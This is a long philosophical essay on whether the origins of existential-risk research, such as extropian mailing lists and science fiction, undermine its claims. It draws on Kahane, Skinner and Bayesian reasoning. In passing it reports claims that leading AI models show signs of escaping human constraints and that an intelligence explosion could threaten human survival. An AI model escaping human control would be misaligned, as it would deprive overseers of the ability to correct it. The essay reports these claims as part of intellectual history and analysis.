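The most careful way to argue from a bad origin is to leave the truth of the belief alone and attack its justification. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduced this kind of argument to two premises and a conclusion. With the usual exception added, it runs:

1. Some cause explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That cause does not track the truth.
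3. So the belief is unjustified, unless the person has independent grounds for it.

A process tracks the truth if it responds to how things are. Eyesight does this fairly well, but tossing a coin doesn't do it at all. A doting mother's judgement of her son doesn't either, since she would admire him whether he did one thing or the opposite. Kahane calls processes that don't track the truth "off track". He allows that a person might be justified in a belief while unaware that an off-track process produced it, but they lose that justification once they find out.

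The first premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with the truth. Kahane observes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this doesn't make relativity any more doubtful. Similarly, some people have suggested that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from hidradenitis suppurativa, a very painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease did set him thinking about the subject, he gave reasons for his conclusions, and a critic has to find something wrong with those reasons. Debunking a belief therefore requires showing that the off-track cause prevented any better influence on it.

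Anyone who dismisses a belief because of its origin must also rule out good reasons found later. Marx might have formed his view because he was ill, then looked for arguments, found sound ones and stayed convinced because of them. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the off-track cause also distorts the search for arguments. In both cases somebody starts with a conclusion and ends with a list of reasons, so the two are hard to tell apart from outside, and the practical way to do it is to read the reasons.

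The same problems arise with the founders of existential-risk research. Science fiction plausibly drew some of them to superintelligence. That would explain their interest, but it would no more discredit their conclusions than Einstein's modest musical gifts discredit his physics. A critic needs the stronger claim that science fiction determined their conclusions, whatever arguments they encountered. This is hard to maintain about Yudkowsky, who at different times reached opposite conclusions about building a superhuman AI. If his reading explains both conclusions, the critic still has to explain what changed in between.

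The argument is much stronger when there are few reasons to examine. In ethics, Kahane writes, people eventually reach beliefs that they support only by intuition, such as the belief that pain is bad in itself. If somebody shows that such an intuition comes from a process that doesn't track the truth, the belief may have no support left. The chance that another justification might turn up later doesn't help much, since the intuition was the reason to look for one.

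Some claims in existential-risk research are of this sort, such as the claim that losing trillions of possible posthuman lives would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. If only people steeped in extropian hopes found this obvious, that would be a good reason to distrust their intuition. But a defender might derive the claim from a general principle that more happy lives are better than fewer. The critic would then need to debunk the principle too, and couldn't do so by pointing to extropian origins, because some utilitarians accepted it long before there were any extropians.

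Debunking arguments are also hard to confine to the beliefs they are meant to discredit. Kahane was writing mainly about philosophers who use evolution to discredit some moral intuitions while keeping others. Peter Singer, for example, dismisses the common reluctance to push one person in front of a trolley to save five because he attributes it to an evolved horror of violence at close quarters. Yet evolution presumably also shaped our feeling that suffering matters, which Singer wants to keep. Kahane thinks that such arguments, if they work at all, force us to radically revise nearly everything we value. Historical debunking has a similar problem. A critic who rejects the hope for a posthuman future because it was strongly felt by a small group of Californians should expect the same scrutiny of the origins of the belief that humanity ought to stay as it is.

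In 2010 the philosopher Roger White questioned the argument's basic mechanism. Learning that your belief has causes unconnected with its truth would remove your support for it if you had been reasoning, "I believe this, so it is probably true," but hardly anyone reasons that way. People usually have some evidence, and learning what caused the belief doesn't change that evidence. White does accept that a belief's origin can sometimes undermine it. If you woke from a coma convinced that Smith had murdered Jones, and the doctors told you that the coma had produced the conviction, you would realise that you had never had any reason to suspect Smith. But often when someone says, "I only believe this because of how my parents raised me," they are deciding to look at the question again, and they may find that their parents were right.

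White also imagined a party whose host, Adam, admits only guests who hold a particular belief. Adam's rule explains why everyone in the room agrees, but not how any one of them came to the belief, so a guest who learns of the rule has no reason yet to give up the belief.

An outsider should be less impressed by how unanimous the party is, however. Kahane mentions a real example of the same effect. Philosophers have long thought it decisive against hedonism that people would refuse to plug into a machine that gave them only pleasant experiences. Tim Mulgan noticed that many undergraduates are not convinced, and that few of those go on to become philosophers. Similarly, people who think it is silly to study human extinction seldom apply for jobs studying it. An outsider can therefore learn rather little from the agreement of those who do apply, even if each of them has excellent reasons.

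### The argument in numbers

A reader might think there is a 10% chance that some technology poses a serious risk, and then learn that the founders of existential-risk research believed it did. How much should this change her estimate?

The answer depends on a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the founders had an 80% chance of coming to believe in the risk if it is serious, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The ratio is then 4. Someone who gave the risk a 10% probability of being serious before considering the founders' belief would start with odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

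Now a historian convinces her that the founders would have believed in the risk either way, because they loved stories about the end of the world. She now puts the chance that they would believe it at 80% whether or not the risk is serious, so the ratio is 1 and multiplying by it changes nothing. She goes back to 10%. She has no reason to go down to zero, because learning that the founders' belief isn't evidence of the risk doesn't show that the belief was false.

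Later she finds separate evidence, such as an experimental result, that is five times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't. The odds become 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. This calculation doesn't use the founders' motives.

| What the reader accepts | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond her starting view | none | 10% |
| The founders' belief is good evidence | 4 | 31% |
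| The founders would have believed it either way | 1 | 10% |
| The historian has an even chance of being right about that | 1.6 | 15% |
| The founders were twice as likely to believe it if it was false | 0.5 | 5% |
| The founders' belief is worthless, but separate evidence supports the risk | 5 | 36% |
| The founders' belief and the separate evidence both count | 20 | 69% |

The even-chance case is probably the most realistic, because historians rarely prove what someone would have believed in other circumstances. Even if the story about the founders is merely plausible, their opinion loses most of its weight as evidence, and the reader's estimate ends up at 15%. The last two estimates show that the history can still matter to someone who has other evidence. If she had trusted the founders as well as the experiment, her estimate would fall from 69% to 36% when she learned that they would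 have believed in the risk anyway. Origins stop mattering only when the other evidence is so strong that the founders' opinion adds almost nothing, as with smoking.

The example assumes that the founders did not influence her original 10%. If she got it from an essay by Bostrom, she has already counted their opinion once, and the historian has given her a reason to start below 10%. The separate evidence must also be independent of the founders. If she relies on a survey in which researchers repeat estimates they learned from the founders, she is counting the founders' opinion again.

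Some recent evidence could serve this purpose for AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published reports in 2026 on how AI agents had behaved during testing and on the risk from a leading developer's models. Such findings could raise or lower the reader's estimate. A critic might object that the people who evaluate AI models often belong to the same circles as the founders' successors. That is a reason to ask whether they would have reported the same thing if the agents had behaved differently. Other people can check the reports against records of what the agents did, which nobody could do with the founders' hunches in 1999. The reader must still judge how large a ratio each report deserves, and the 5 in the example is invented.

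### What a history can do besides debunk

In *The Archimedean Urge*, Srinivasan (2015) accepts that a belief can have an accidental origin and still be true and justified. She also observes that more and more philosophers use origins as grounds for scepticism about metaphysics as well as ethics. In a 2019 paper on genealogy and "worldmaking", she argues that a critical history can instead show how a way of describing the world affects the people who live in it, and that they could describe it differently.

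This suits part of the dispute much better than debunking does. A definition of existential catastrophe isn't true or false as a forecast is, so it makes little sense to ask whether the process that produced it tracked the truth, but one can ask what follows from using it. If researchers define the worst outcomes by how much future value they destroy, a famine that kills hundreds of millions but lets civilisation recover will rank far below a small chance of extinction, and funders may follow that ranking. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about the field's definition is partly about such consequences. The history shows that particular people chose the definition at a particular time, which makes it easier to imagine choosing another, though it doesn't show that another would be better.

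The history of a practice can also support keeping it. Queloz (2018), in *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons*, considers accounts that show what a practice was originally for. If people had good reason to adopt it because of problems they faced, and we face the same problems, we have good reason to keep it. Defenders of existential-risk research could give such an account of the 1990s, when a few people on a mailing list were discussing dangers from technologies that did not exist yet and that few officials had reason to think about.

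The weak point in such a story is that conditions may have changed so much that the original reason no longer applies, which Queloz calls continuity failure. When hardly anyone was thinking about these dangers, it may have been sensible to speculate beyond the evidence and to accept arguments from anyone who had them. Researchers who now advise governments need different habits. So a defender who praises the founders' foresight has to show that the work still requires what they did well.

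Ward argues more generally that genealogical criticism can be fallacious in one sense and still be useful in an inquiry. Knowing how someone came to a belief can show which problems they thought important and which habits of argument they took for granted. For example, a critic who reads the old mailing lists might think to check today's risk estimates for an assumption about space colonisation, but would still have to find it there.

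### Turning the argument on the critics

In 1941 C. S. Lewis coined the name Bulverism for assuming that opponents are wrong and explaining how they came to be so silly, without first showing that they are wrong. He named it after an imaginary character, Ezekiel Bulver, who heard his parents quarrelling when he was five. His father maintained that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he would never need to refute anyone again.

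Lewis insisted that you must show that someone is wrong before you explain why. If you suspect that a man's claim to have plenty of money in the bank is wishful thinking, Lewis says you should go through his accounts first and consider his psychology only if the sums are wrong. This advice is less useful for beliefs that nobody can check directly, which are also the beliefs for which Kahane's argument has most force. Lewis's other warning applies to every belief. Each side can explain the other's opinions by their psychological origins, and if both do so, neither has any reason to listen.

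That suggests a test, which is that someone who uses an origin against an opponent should accept the same form of argument against themselves. Ballantyne (2015) notes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that people often dismiss what others tell them by attributing it to bias, though they can seldom claim to be free of bias themselves. Two defenders of the movements that Torres and Gebru criticise have in effect applied this test by giving the critics an unflattering origin of their own.

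One of them published an essay, *The Great Idolatry*, and shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum. It traces opposition to TESCREAL back to Christian theology. In its account, during the Reformation, Jesuits and later high-church Anglicans attacked Calvinists for denying free will and for trusting texts above tradition, ritual and art. Opponents of the Enlightenment adopted these complaints after the French Revolution. Artists and humanists turned them against markets and machines, and activists brought them to the political left in the 1960s. The essay calls the resulting outlook R9PRESENTATIONALism, an acronym with nine Ps, which stand for words such as "participatory" and "performative". One forum reader asked whether the essay was satire, and another asked how to check whether the history was true.

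The essay is a weaker debunking argument than the one it answers. Torres can point to emails in which Bostrom and Yudkowsky addressed the extropians under their own names, a few years before they founded institutes. The essay connects Gebru and Torres with Jesuits who died more than three centuries ago, mainly by resemblance. But plenty of people dislike grand technological schemes without having been influenced by the Counter-Reformation. To show that these critics inherited their dislike, the author would have to meet the kind of tests for influence that the historian Quentin Skinner proposed. The author admits to not being an expert and calls the summary hugely oversimplified.

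Even with better evidence, the history wouldn't show that the critics are wrong. A Jesuit who warned that people with a perfect plan may commit atrocities for it could have been right, whatever his reasons for disliking Calvinists. Likewise, the origins of Gebru and Torres's outlook don't affect their claims about who has money and influence in AI, which anyone can investigate without studying theology.

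But *The Great Idolatry* also contains a good argument that doesn't depend on the genealogy. Critics often say that TESCREAL is a religion in disguise, because it promises an end to death and suffering. *The Great Idolatry* replies, "so what?" Few of these critics think religion is bad in itself, and most would defend a religious minority from anyone who dismissed its beliefs for being religious. They therefore need to say what is wrong with this particular promise. The same reply works against the rest of the essay, which objects to the critics' own views because they descend from a religion.

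The other attempt is Ćirković's review of Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025). Becker, a science journalist with a background in physics, attacks existential-risk research, plans to settle space and the billionaires who pay for both. Ćirković calls the book an ideologically charged pamphlet. He attributes Becker's support for regulation and high taxes to radical socialism, accuses him of stoking envy of Silicon Valley, and suggests that something must have frightened him since 2018, when Becker wrote a fine essay in praise of scientific daring.

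Even if all these remarks about how Becker came to his views were true, they would not refute him. People do sometimes change their minds because of an argument. Ćirković makes a better point about money. Becker writes of Silicon Valley's "kept futurists", and Ćirković replies that Becker's own book acknowledges a grant from a billionaire's foundation. This is a fair use of the symmetry test, because it is hard for Becker to claim that a rich patron discredits a writer while asking readers to trust his book. The reply still doesn't show whether the futurists are right.

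Elsewhere in the same review, Ćirković does address a belief on its merits. The critic Adam Kirsch, whose book the review also covers, fears that transhumanism would lead to a world without people like us. Ćirković treats him as a sincere investigator and argues from biology that posthumans need not mean the end of humans, since simple microbes survived the arrival of complex cells and birds did well alongside mammals. One can dispute this, because humans wiped out the dodo and a much more powerful species might treat us the same way. But readers can argue about that as a question of evolution, without asking what kind of person Kirsch is.

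He also argues against Becker directly, with mixed success. He says it is contradictory to call superintelligent AI impossible and then demand regulation to prevent companies from building it. That would be a contradiction if preventing superintelligence were the regulation's only purpose. But companies that chase an impossible goal can still waste electricity and mislead investors, and a government might want to stop them. He sees a similar contradiction in Becker's claims that people will never leave Earth and that space settlement will take resources from worthier causes. Both claims can be true, because a hopeless project can still be very expensive.

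Ćirković's argument about Mars is stronger. Becker wrote that if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were on its way, you would be better off on Earth than in the sort of Mars base Elon Musk wants to build, because the base would depend on supplies. Ćirković answers that every settlement depends on supplies at first and that this one would almost certainly become self-sufficient in time. He compares Becker to a Sumerian who sees the first stone wheels and concludes that countries without the right stone will always have to import them. This doesn't refute Becker's claim about an early base, but that claim doesn't show that a base would never help. Ćirković doesn't say how long self-sufficiency would take, which is a question for engineers.

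Becker also objects to the idea that humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous period, after which the risk of extinction will fall to almost nothing, according to a summary of his book on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *More Everything Forever*. Some longtermists need this idea because a future of billions of years is worth planning for only if people are likely to survive for a good part of it. Becker thinks it implausible that anyone could keep the risk so low for so long, and highly speculative to rely on a well-behaved AGI to do it. A longtermist could reply that people on many planets would be harder to wipe out than people on one, or that even a small chance of such a future is worth a great deal. Becker's opinions about taxation have no bearing on whether either reply succeeds.

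## How can a historian show that an assumption was inherited?

An inherited assumption is a premise that people use today because earlier members of the same line of thought used it. The hard part is proving that the earlier use led to the later one. Finding the same idea in an extropian's email from 1996 and a grant application from 2026 shows only a resemblance, since the applicant may have got the idea from somebody else or thought of it without help.

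Historians of socialism spent decades on a similar question: whether the German Marxist Eduard Bernstein got his belief in gradual reform from the Fabian Society. Bernstein moved to London in 1888 and went to lectures at the Society, whose members wanted to reach socialism by gradual reform. By the late 1890s he wanted the same thing. His friends and enemies agreed that he had started looking at the world through English spectacles, and most later historians agreed with them. Bernstein denied it, but the historians replied that a German socialist could not have admitted to English influences without losing his political standing.

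As Hyrkkänen (1983) objected in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, this explained away an awkward piece of evidence without proving anything. One of the historians had even found many people in other countries who thought like Bernstein before he did. Hyrkkänen suspected that Bernstein and the Fabians had faced similar problems and reached similar answers.

### Skinner's conditions

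Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, thought the whole practice was shaky. A claim that one writer influenced another, as Skinner (1966) put it in *The Limits of Historical Explanations*, can be "no higher than a bet or guess". In 1969 he set out what it would take to do better. In the form usually given now, the test has three conditions:

1. The later writer knew the earlier writer's work.
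2. The later writer could not have found the idea in anyone else.
3. The later writer could not have reached the idea alone.

In the 1969 version that Hyrkkänen reports, the first condition required only that the two doctrines be similar, which anyone claiming an influence already believes.

Few claims of influence hold up. Textbooks used to explain John Locke's politics by the influence of Thomas Hobbes, but Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, found that this claim fails. A later writer's own acknowledgment of an influence is also weak evidence, because people name famous predecessors to borrow prestige or to hide a duller or more embarrassing source. So the question isn't settled when effective altruists credit Peter Singer and leave out the transhumanists, or when Yudkowsky credits a novelist.

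The third condition is nearly impossible to meet, because it requires proof of what somebody could not have thought. Skinner himself advised in 1966 that historians stop looking for influences and describe the whole situation in which both writers worked. But the conditions are still useful for ranking claims, since a claim that meets the first two is better than a claim that meets only the first.

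Scholars who study medieval manuscripts trace copying through shared mistakes. Two scribes who copy a text correctly will agree whether or not either saw the other's copy, but they are unlikely to make the same odd slip independently. Likewise, a shared odd phrase or arbitrary choice is good evidence that an idea passed from one person to another, while a sensible idea that many people hold is poor evidence. Blau's collection on Skinner's 1969 essay, *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas and Beyond*, includes work on computational methods, which would suit the extropians' archive. A historian could search its messages for unusual phrases that appear there first and later in existential-risk papers.

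### Finding precursors everywhere

Skinner also warned against reading later doctrines back into earlier texts. Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer, made some remarks about the roles of a ruler and a sovereign people. Modern readers saw the separation of powers in these remarks and argued about whether he had founded the doctrine. Skinner thought this debate was meaningless because Marsilius was following Aristotle and was not discussing political freedom, and the concern behind the later doctrine arose about two centuries after his death.

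Modern readers can easily read the extropians in the same way. Hara Ra's 1996 message mentioned ruthless AI in a discussion of why we see no signs of alien civilizations, which is a different question from how to train a machine safely. A modern reader who finds "AI risk" in the message is adding some of that meaning. Admirers do this to show that the extropians were far-sighted, and critics do it to show that nothing has changed since.

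A related mistake is to describe abstractions as if they acted like people. Dunn (1968), in *The Identity of the History of Ideas*, complained about histories in which Science is always wrestling with Theology. Accounts in which transhumanism adopts the language of safety, or TESCREAL drives the race to build AGI, make the same mistake. A history of influence should name the people who passed an idea on and the people who received it.

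### How organisations keep their founders' habits

An assumption can also survive without anyone being persuaded of it. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that organisations keep features from the period when they were founded, which sociologists now call imprinting. For example, he noticed that American industries formed before the age of factories still relied more on unpaid family labour than newer industries did. James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton later studied young technology companies in Silicon Valley and found that a founder's first ideas about how to treat employees helped predict how many managers the company had years later.

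Stinchcombe gave three reasons why an old feature might last. It may still be the best way of doing the job. Tradition, ideology or people with something to lose may protect it. Or the organisation may have no competitors that could punish it for doing the job badly. This last reason applies uncomfortably well to research on extinction, because institutes can't be judged by waiting to see whose views about extinction prove correct.

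There are at least three ways in which existential-risk organisations could have preserved their founders' assumptions:

- **Hiring.** Bostrom's institute at Oxford took on Sandberg, whom he knew from transhumanism. Directors tend to hire people who find their questions sensible, and those people go on to hire others.
- **Funding.** Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, lists some of the early donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found institutes in both Cambridges and gave to Bostrom's, while Open Philanthropy, the foundation of a Facebook co-founder, pledged it more than $15 million. A donor who was persuaded by Bostrom's argument will probably look for projects that fit it, and applicants soon learn how to describe their work.
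- **Standard texts.** A newcomer who needs a definition of existential risk will usually cite Bostrom's. A paper on volcanoes can then carry a premise about posthumanity that its author never considered.

A historian can check each of these against records such as staff lists, grant reports and citations. The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 also provides a rough test. If the institute's definitions stay in use, texts or donors must now be preserving them.

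Imprinting does not determine what a field's researchers later think, though. When Cremer and Kemp first circulated their critique of the field's founding assumptions, Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre that Bostrom's work had helped to inspire. A definition may also have lasted because it is useful, which is Stinchcombe's first reason.

### The intelligence explosion

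The idea of an "intelligence explosion", the one most often traced to the extropians, predates them. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, published it under that name in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

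Even Good may have had sources. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) traces the idea of runaway AI to the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered it in the mid-1940s and rejected it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, knew Good's work by 1993, when he quoted it at length in a NASA symposium paper predicting a technological "Singularity". But Vinge had been publishing stories about artificially raised intelligence since the 1960s, and could well have reached the idea by writing them. Yudkowsky has said that he found it as a teenager in one of Vinge's books. He could also have found it in Moravec, whom the extropians admired, or in Good.

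Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1999 Yudkowsky told the extropians that a superhuman AI was humanity's main hope of survival. The similarity alone doesn't show that he inherited the idea from Good, because people who fear a new weapon and believe in clever machines can easily arrive at that hope on their own. Yudkowsky gave his own reason for it, his fear of nanotechnology.

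The general idea therefore meets Skinner's first condition at each step, but fails the second and probably the third. Although the extropians passed the idea on, someone who finds it in Good's paper today did not get it from them.

Yudkowsky's "seed AI", the self-rewriting program he planned to build, is a better candidate for inheritance because it is more specific. Bostrom used the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He had known Yudkowsky's work since the mailing list, and two people are unlikely to coin the same odd phrase independently. A critic tracing the extropians' influence on present research should look for this kind of detail.

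### The value of future generations

Critics often treat longtermists' concern for people who do not exist yet as a transhumanist idea, but philosophers had it first.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick wrote that the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. He also thought that utilitarians should aim for the greatest total happiness, even if a larger population left each person slightly less happy. Derek Parfit drew the conclusion about extinction at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation was only a few thousand years old and the Earth would stay habitable for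 at least a billion more. He argued that people who care most about science, art or moral progress, rather than total happiness, also have reason to agree, since all of these had barely begun.

The astronomer Carl Sagan had made a similar argument in 1983. He assumed that the population would stay at about 5 billion, that people would live for about 100 years, and that humanity would last for 10 million years, which he took to be typical for a successful species. That gives 100,000 successive lifetimes with 5 billion people in each, or 500 trillion people to come. Extinction would therefore be about a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions.

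Max More's Principles promised their readers a boundless future, and extropians with cryonics contracts hoped to see it themselves. Wanting to live another thousand years does not commit anyone to caring about strangers born after that.

The extropians and their allies did contribute the scale of the estimates. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses the chance of at least 100 trillion lives, and vastly more if minds can run on computers. At the lower figure, about five seconds of delay loses as many lives as Sagan counted in the entire human future. Bostrom had combined an old principle about the value of happy lives with transhumanist expectations about where people would live and what they would be made of.

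Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism*, a history of transhumanist politics, describes some of the influence as running in the opposite direction, crediting Bostrom's institute with bringing utilitarian ideas into transhumanism.

| Claim of influence | Knew the work | Could not have found it elsewhere | Could not have reached it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good on Vinge, about the intelligence explosion | Yes, by 1993 | No | Doubtful |
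| Vinge on Yudkowsky, about the same | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Yudkowsky on Bostrom, about "seed AI" | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Extropians on Ord, about future generations | Yes, through Bostrom | No | No |

Ord also studied under Parfit, so we don't need a mailing list to explain how he came to hold the principle. He may still have got his sense of how large the future could be from Bostrom.

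### Other ancestors for the fear of extinction

Physicists worried about ending the world before extropianism existed. During the Second World War, scientists on the American atomic bomb project calculated whether an explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. In a manifesto they signed in 1955, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein asked whether humanity would put an end to itself. In his 1982 bestseller *The Fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell wrote at length about the difference between killing everyone alive and preventing future generations from being born.

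At least one of these other lines of thought reached the founders directly. The philosopher John Leslie had written about the "doomsday argument". Roughly, it says that if trillions of people are still to come, it would be surprising to find ourselves among the first hundred billion or so, which is a reason to think fewer are coming. Bostrom defended the argument in 1999 in *Mind*, a leading philosophy journal, and Hanson had also referred the extropians to Leslie's book. The founders therefore inherited some of their interest in extinction from a philosopher whose thinking didn't depend on extropianism.

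Thomas Moynihan goes back much further in *X-Risk* (2020), a history of how people discovered that humanity could die out. According to Harper, a scholar of environmental studies, Moynihan presents this discovery as a triumph of the Enlightenment, when scientists and philosophers realised that the universe might contain no other minds and did not guarantee that ours would survive. Harper objects that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book's 424 pages. Moynihan was also the unofficial historian of Bostrom's institute, which gave him some reason to prefer a flattering account of the field's origins.

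Harper offers a darker history. After Darwin, many British intellectuals thought that the human species might decay or die out, and that selective breeding could save it. In 1923 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future in which only growing embryos outside the womb had saved civilisation from the fertility of "less desirable" people. In 1936 the biologist Julian Huxley warned that without eugenics, humanity would gradually destroy itself.

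Harper is right about the omission, since Moynihan can't claim Haldane as an ancestor without including the eugenics. But the darker history and the brighter one both rely heavily on resemblance, which is weak evidence of inheritance. Harper calls Haldane an "early x-risk aficionado", which is very close to calling Marsilius a theorist of the separation of powers. The eugenicists mostly feared that the wrong people were having children, while the physicists and Schell feared the bomb and needed no theory of breeding to do so. Hughes did call modern transhumanists Haldane's descendants, but that documented connection concerns improving humans more than preventing their extinction.

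Existential-risk research has many possible intellectual ancestors, and which one a historian chooses depends on whose beliefs need explaining. Skinner pointed out that most seventeenth-century political thinking was certainly not like that of Hobbes or Locke, who were far too systematic to be typical. Bostrom and Yudkowsky may be similarly poor guides to what most people in the field think. Someone who studies nuclear winter is working on Sagan's subject and may never have needed the work of either.

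### Did the recent converts get there by themselves?

In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Yoshua Bengio began publicly urging people to take extinction by AI seriously. Defenders of existential-risk research like to cite them because neither was an extropian, but both had access to the founders' ideas.

In 2015 Raffi Khatchadourian profiled Bostrom in the *New Yorker*, after watching him talk to Hinton at a meeting in London. Hinton was gloomy about how governments would use AI, but he did not expect human-level machines for decades and went on with his research. Eight years later he gave a different reason for alarm. He had come to think that digital networks might learn better than brains, because thousands of copies can share what each one learns.

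This makes it hard to say that Bostrom converted him. Hinton had heard the argument in 2015 without acting on it, and he changed his mind after seeing what the machines could do, which he was unusually qualified to judge. But he also had Bostrom's question in mind when he looked at them, so his conclusion was not entirely independent of Bostrom's work.

Bengio's case is similar. He says he had come across such warnings before 2023, partly through the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but took them seriously only after using ChatGPT. Russell discusses Bostrom in *Human Compatible* (2019), so some of the founders' thinking probably reached Bengio second-hand. But Russell also quotes Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want.

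The people who have taken up these concerns most recently are further from the Extropians. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", an essay warning that leading AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Good coined the phrase "intelligence explosion", and *Superintelligence* has been available in Chinese since 2015, so the vocabulary probably came from English-language writing by some route. It is much less likely that the essay's writers also absorbed Max More's views on government. The claim about signs of escape concerns recent models, so it could not have been copied from *Superintelligence*, which was published in 2014.

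So none of them reached the view in isolation, and Skinner's second and third conditions would be hard to meet for any of them. They also did not adopt everything that came with the view. Bengio, for example, has written of his fear for his children and grandchild, which a person can feel without a theory about trillions of posthumans.

### Did longtermism come before effective altruism?

The philosopher Alice Crary makes the boldest recent claim of inheritance. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a talk she gave in Delft in April, Crary (2026) argued that "Longtermism comes before not after EA [effective altruism]" and is not a late form of it. Much of her case consists of dates, most of which are correct.

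| Crary's date | How it holds up |
|---|---|
| Singer's argument about poverty, 1972 | Right |
| Bostrom co-founds the World Transhumanist Association, 1998 | Right |
| Yudkowsky starts two blogs, early 2000s | Wrong. He began writing for *Overcoming Bias* in 2006 and started LessWrong in 2009 |
| Bostrom coins "existential risk", 2002 | Right for the journal; the extropians heard of the paper in May 2001 |
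| "Astronomical Waste", 2003 | Right |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 | Right |
| Ord works with Bostrom by 2006 | Right; they published a paper together that year |
| Yudkowsky posts about "effective altruism", 2007 | Right year, but a passing remark |
| Ord active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009 | Plausible; she cites his LessWrong user page |
| Giving What We Can, 2009 | Right |
| Effective altruism gets its name, 2011 | Right |
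| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Right |
| MacAskill coins "longtermism", 2017 | Matches his own account |

Whether effective altruism or longtermism came first depends on what one dates. Effective altruism's ideas are older, since Singer published in 1972, Parfit in 1984 and Bostrom in 2003. Its name is also older, dating from 2011, while longtermism's dates from 2017. Crary puts longtermism first, which is right for organisations, because Bostrom's institute opened four years before Giving What We Can. But her order follows from her choice to date longtermism from Bostrom's articles and effective altruism from its charities and name, treating Singer's essay as part of the story the movement tells about itself.

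Even a correct chronology would not show that one movement came out of the other. Crary writes that effective altruism "stemmed from" discussions related to AGI, and that Ord "would have been aware" of the rationalists' route to it. These claims address Skinner's first condition but not the other two. Ord could have got the duty to give from Singer, and the habit of comparing charities from health economists. Two former hedge-fund analysts founded GiveWell in New York in 2007, and it was also comparing charities before Giving What We Can existed.

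Yudkowsky's 2007 post illustrates Marsilius's problem. It is about scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel much the same about a small disaster and a large one. In the study it describes, people were willing to pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who wants to be an "effective altruist" must think about the zeros in such numbers. The post shares both this idea and the phrase with effective altruism, so the resemblance is closer than in Marsilius's case. But Crary would still need to show that the people who chose the name in 2011 got it from Yudkowsky.

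She also gets the geography wrong when she says longtermism originated in Silicon Valley. More and Bell started *Extropy* in Los Angeles, and Bostrom was in London when he helped found the World Transhumanist Association.

Crary previously gave the usual account of longtermism's origins. Her essay for *Radical Philosophy*, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, called it "an outgrowth of Effective Altruism" and described population ethics, the study of how to value possible future people, as its "original home". Her later talk restores something that Ord and MacAskill's books leave out, but nothing in it shows that her earlier account of the philosophy was mistaken. Longtermism could have roots in both population ethics and transhumanism.

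### One transhumanism or several?

Crary also calls Silicon Valley transhumanism "staunchly libertarian", and Grba describes a "techno-utopian complex" in which transhumanism, utilitarianism and longtermism reinforce one another. But historians who have read the transhumanists closely find more than one worldview among them. If there is only one, it hardly matters which part of the complex passed it on.

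The political theorist Apolline Taillandier studied mostly American writing since the 1960s on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence. *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) distinguishes three pictures of the posthuman future: Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. Each involves a different idea of what drives history: the unlimited liberty of a person remade by technology, the market's ability to organise knowledge, or the rational adding-up of everyone's interests over the long term. Taillandier finds that these ideas partly conflict. A second essay, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, separates libertarian, liberal and conservative visions, which range from utopias to warnings of catastrophe.

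Bell and Taillandier start earlier, with Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, socialists who expected to remake humanity after abolishing capitalism. They draw their sharpest contrast between More and Bostrom. More wanted to do without the state, and looked to the high seas and outer space for places to live beyond its reach. Bostrom argued that states would have to coordinate against existential risks, and that preventing the destruction of humanity could override a nation's sovereignty. He also considered a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, which might be an AI. The idea of a singleton appalled some libertarian transhumanists.

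Transhumanists of all kinds tend to think that changing human nature matters more than improving institutions. They give scientific or economic elites a leading role in choosing humanity's future, and they put the species above the nation. Most also want humanity to spread into space, though Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", did not.

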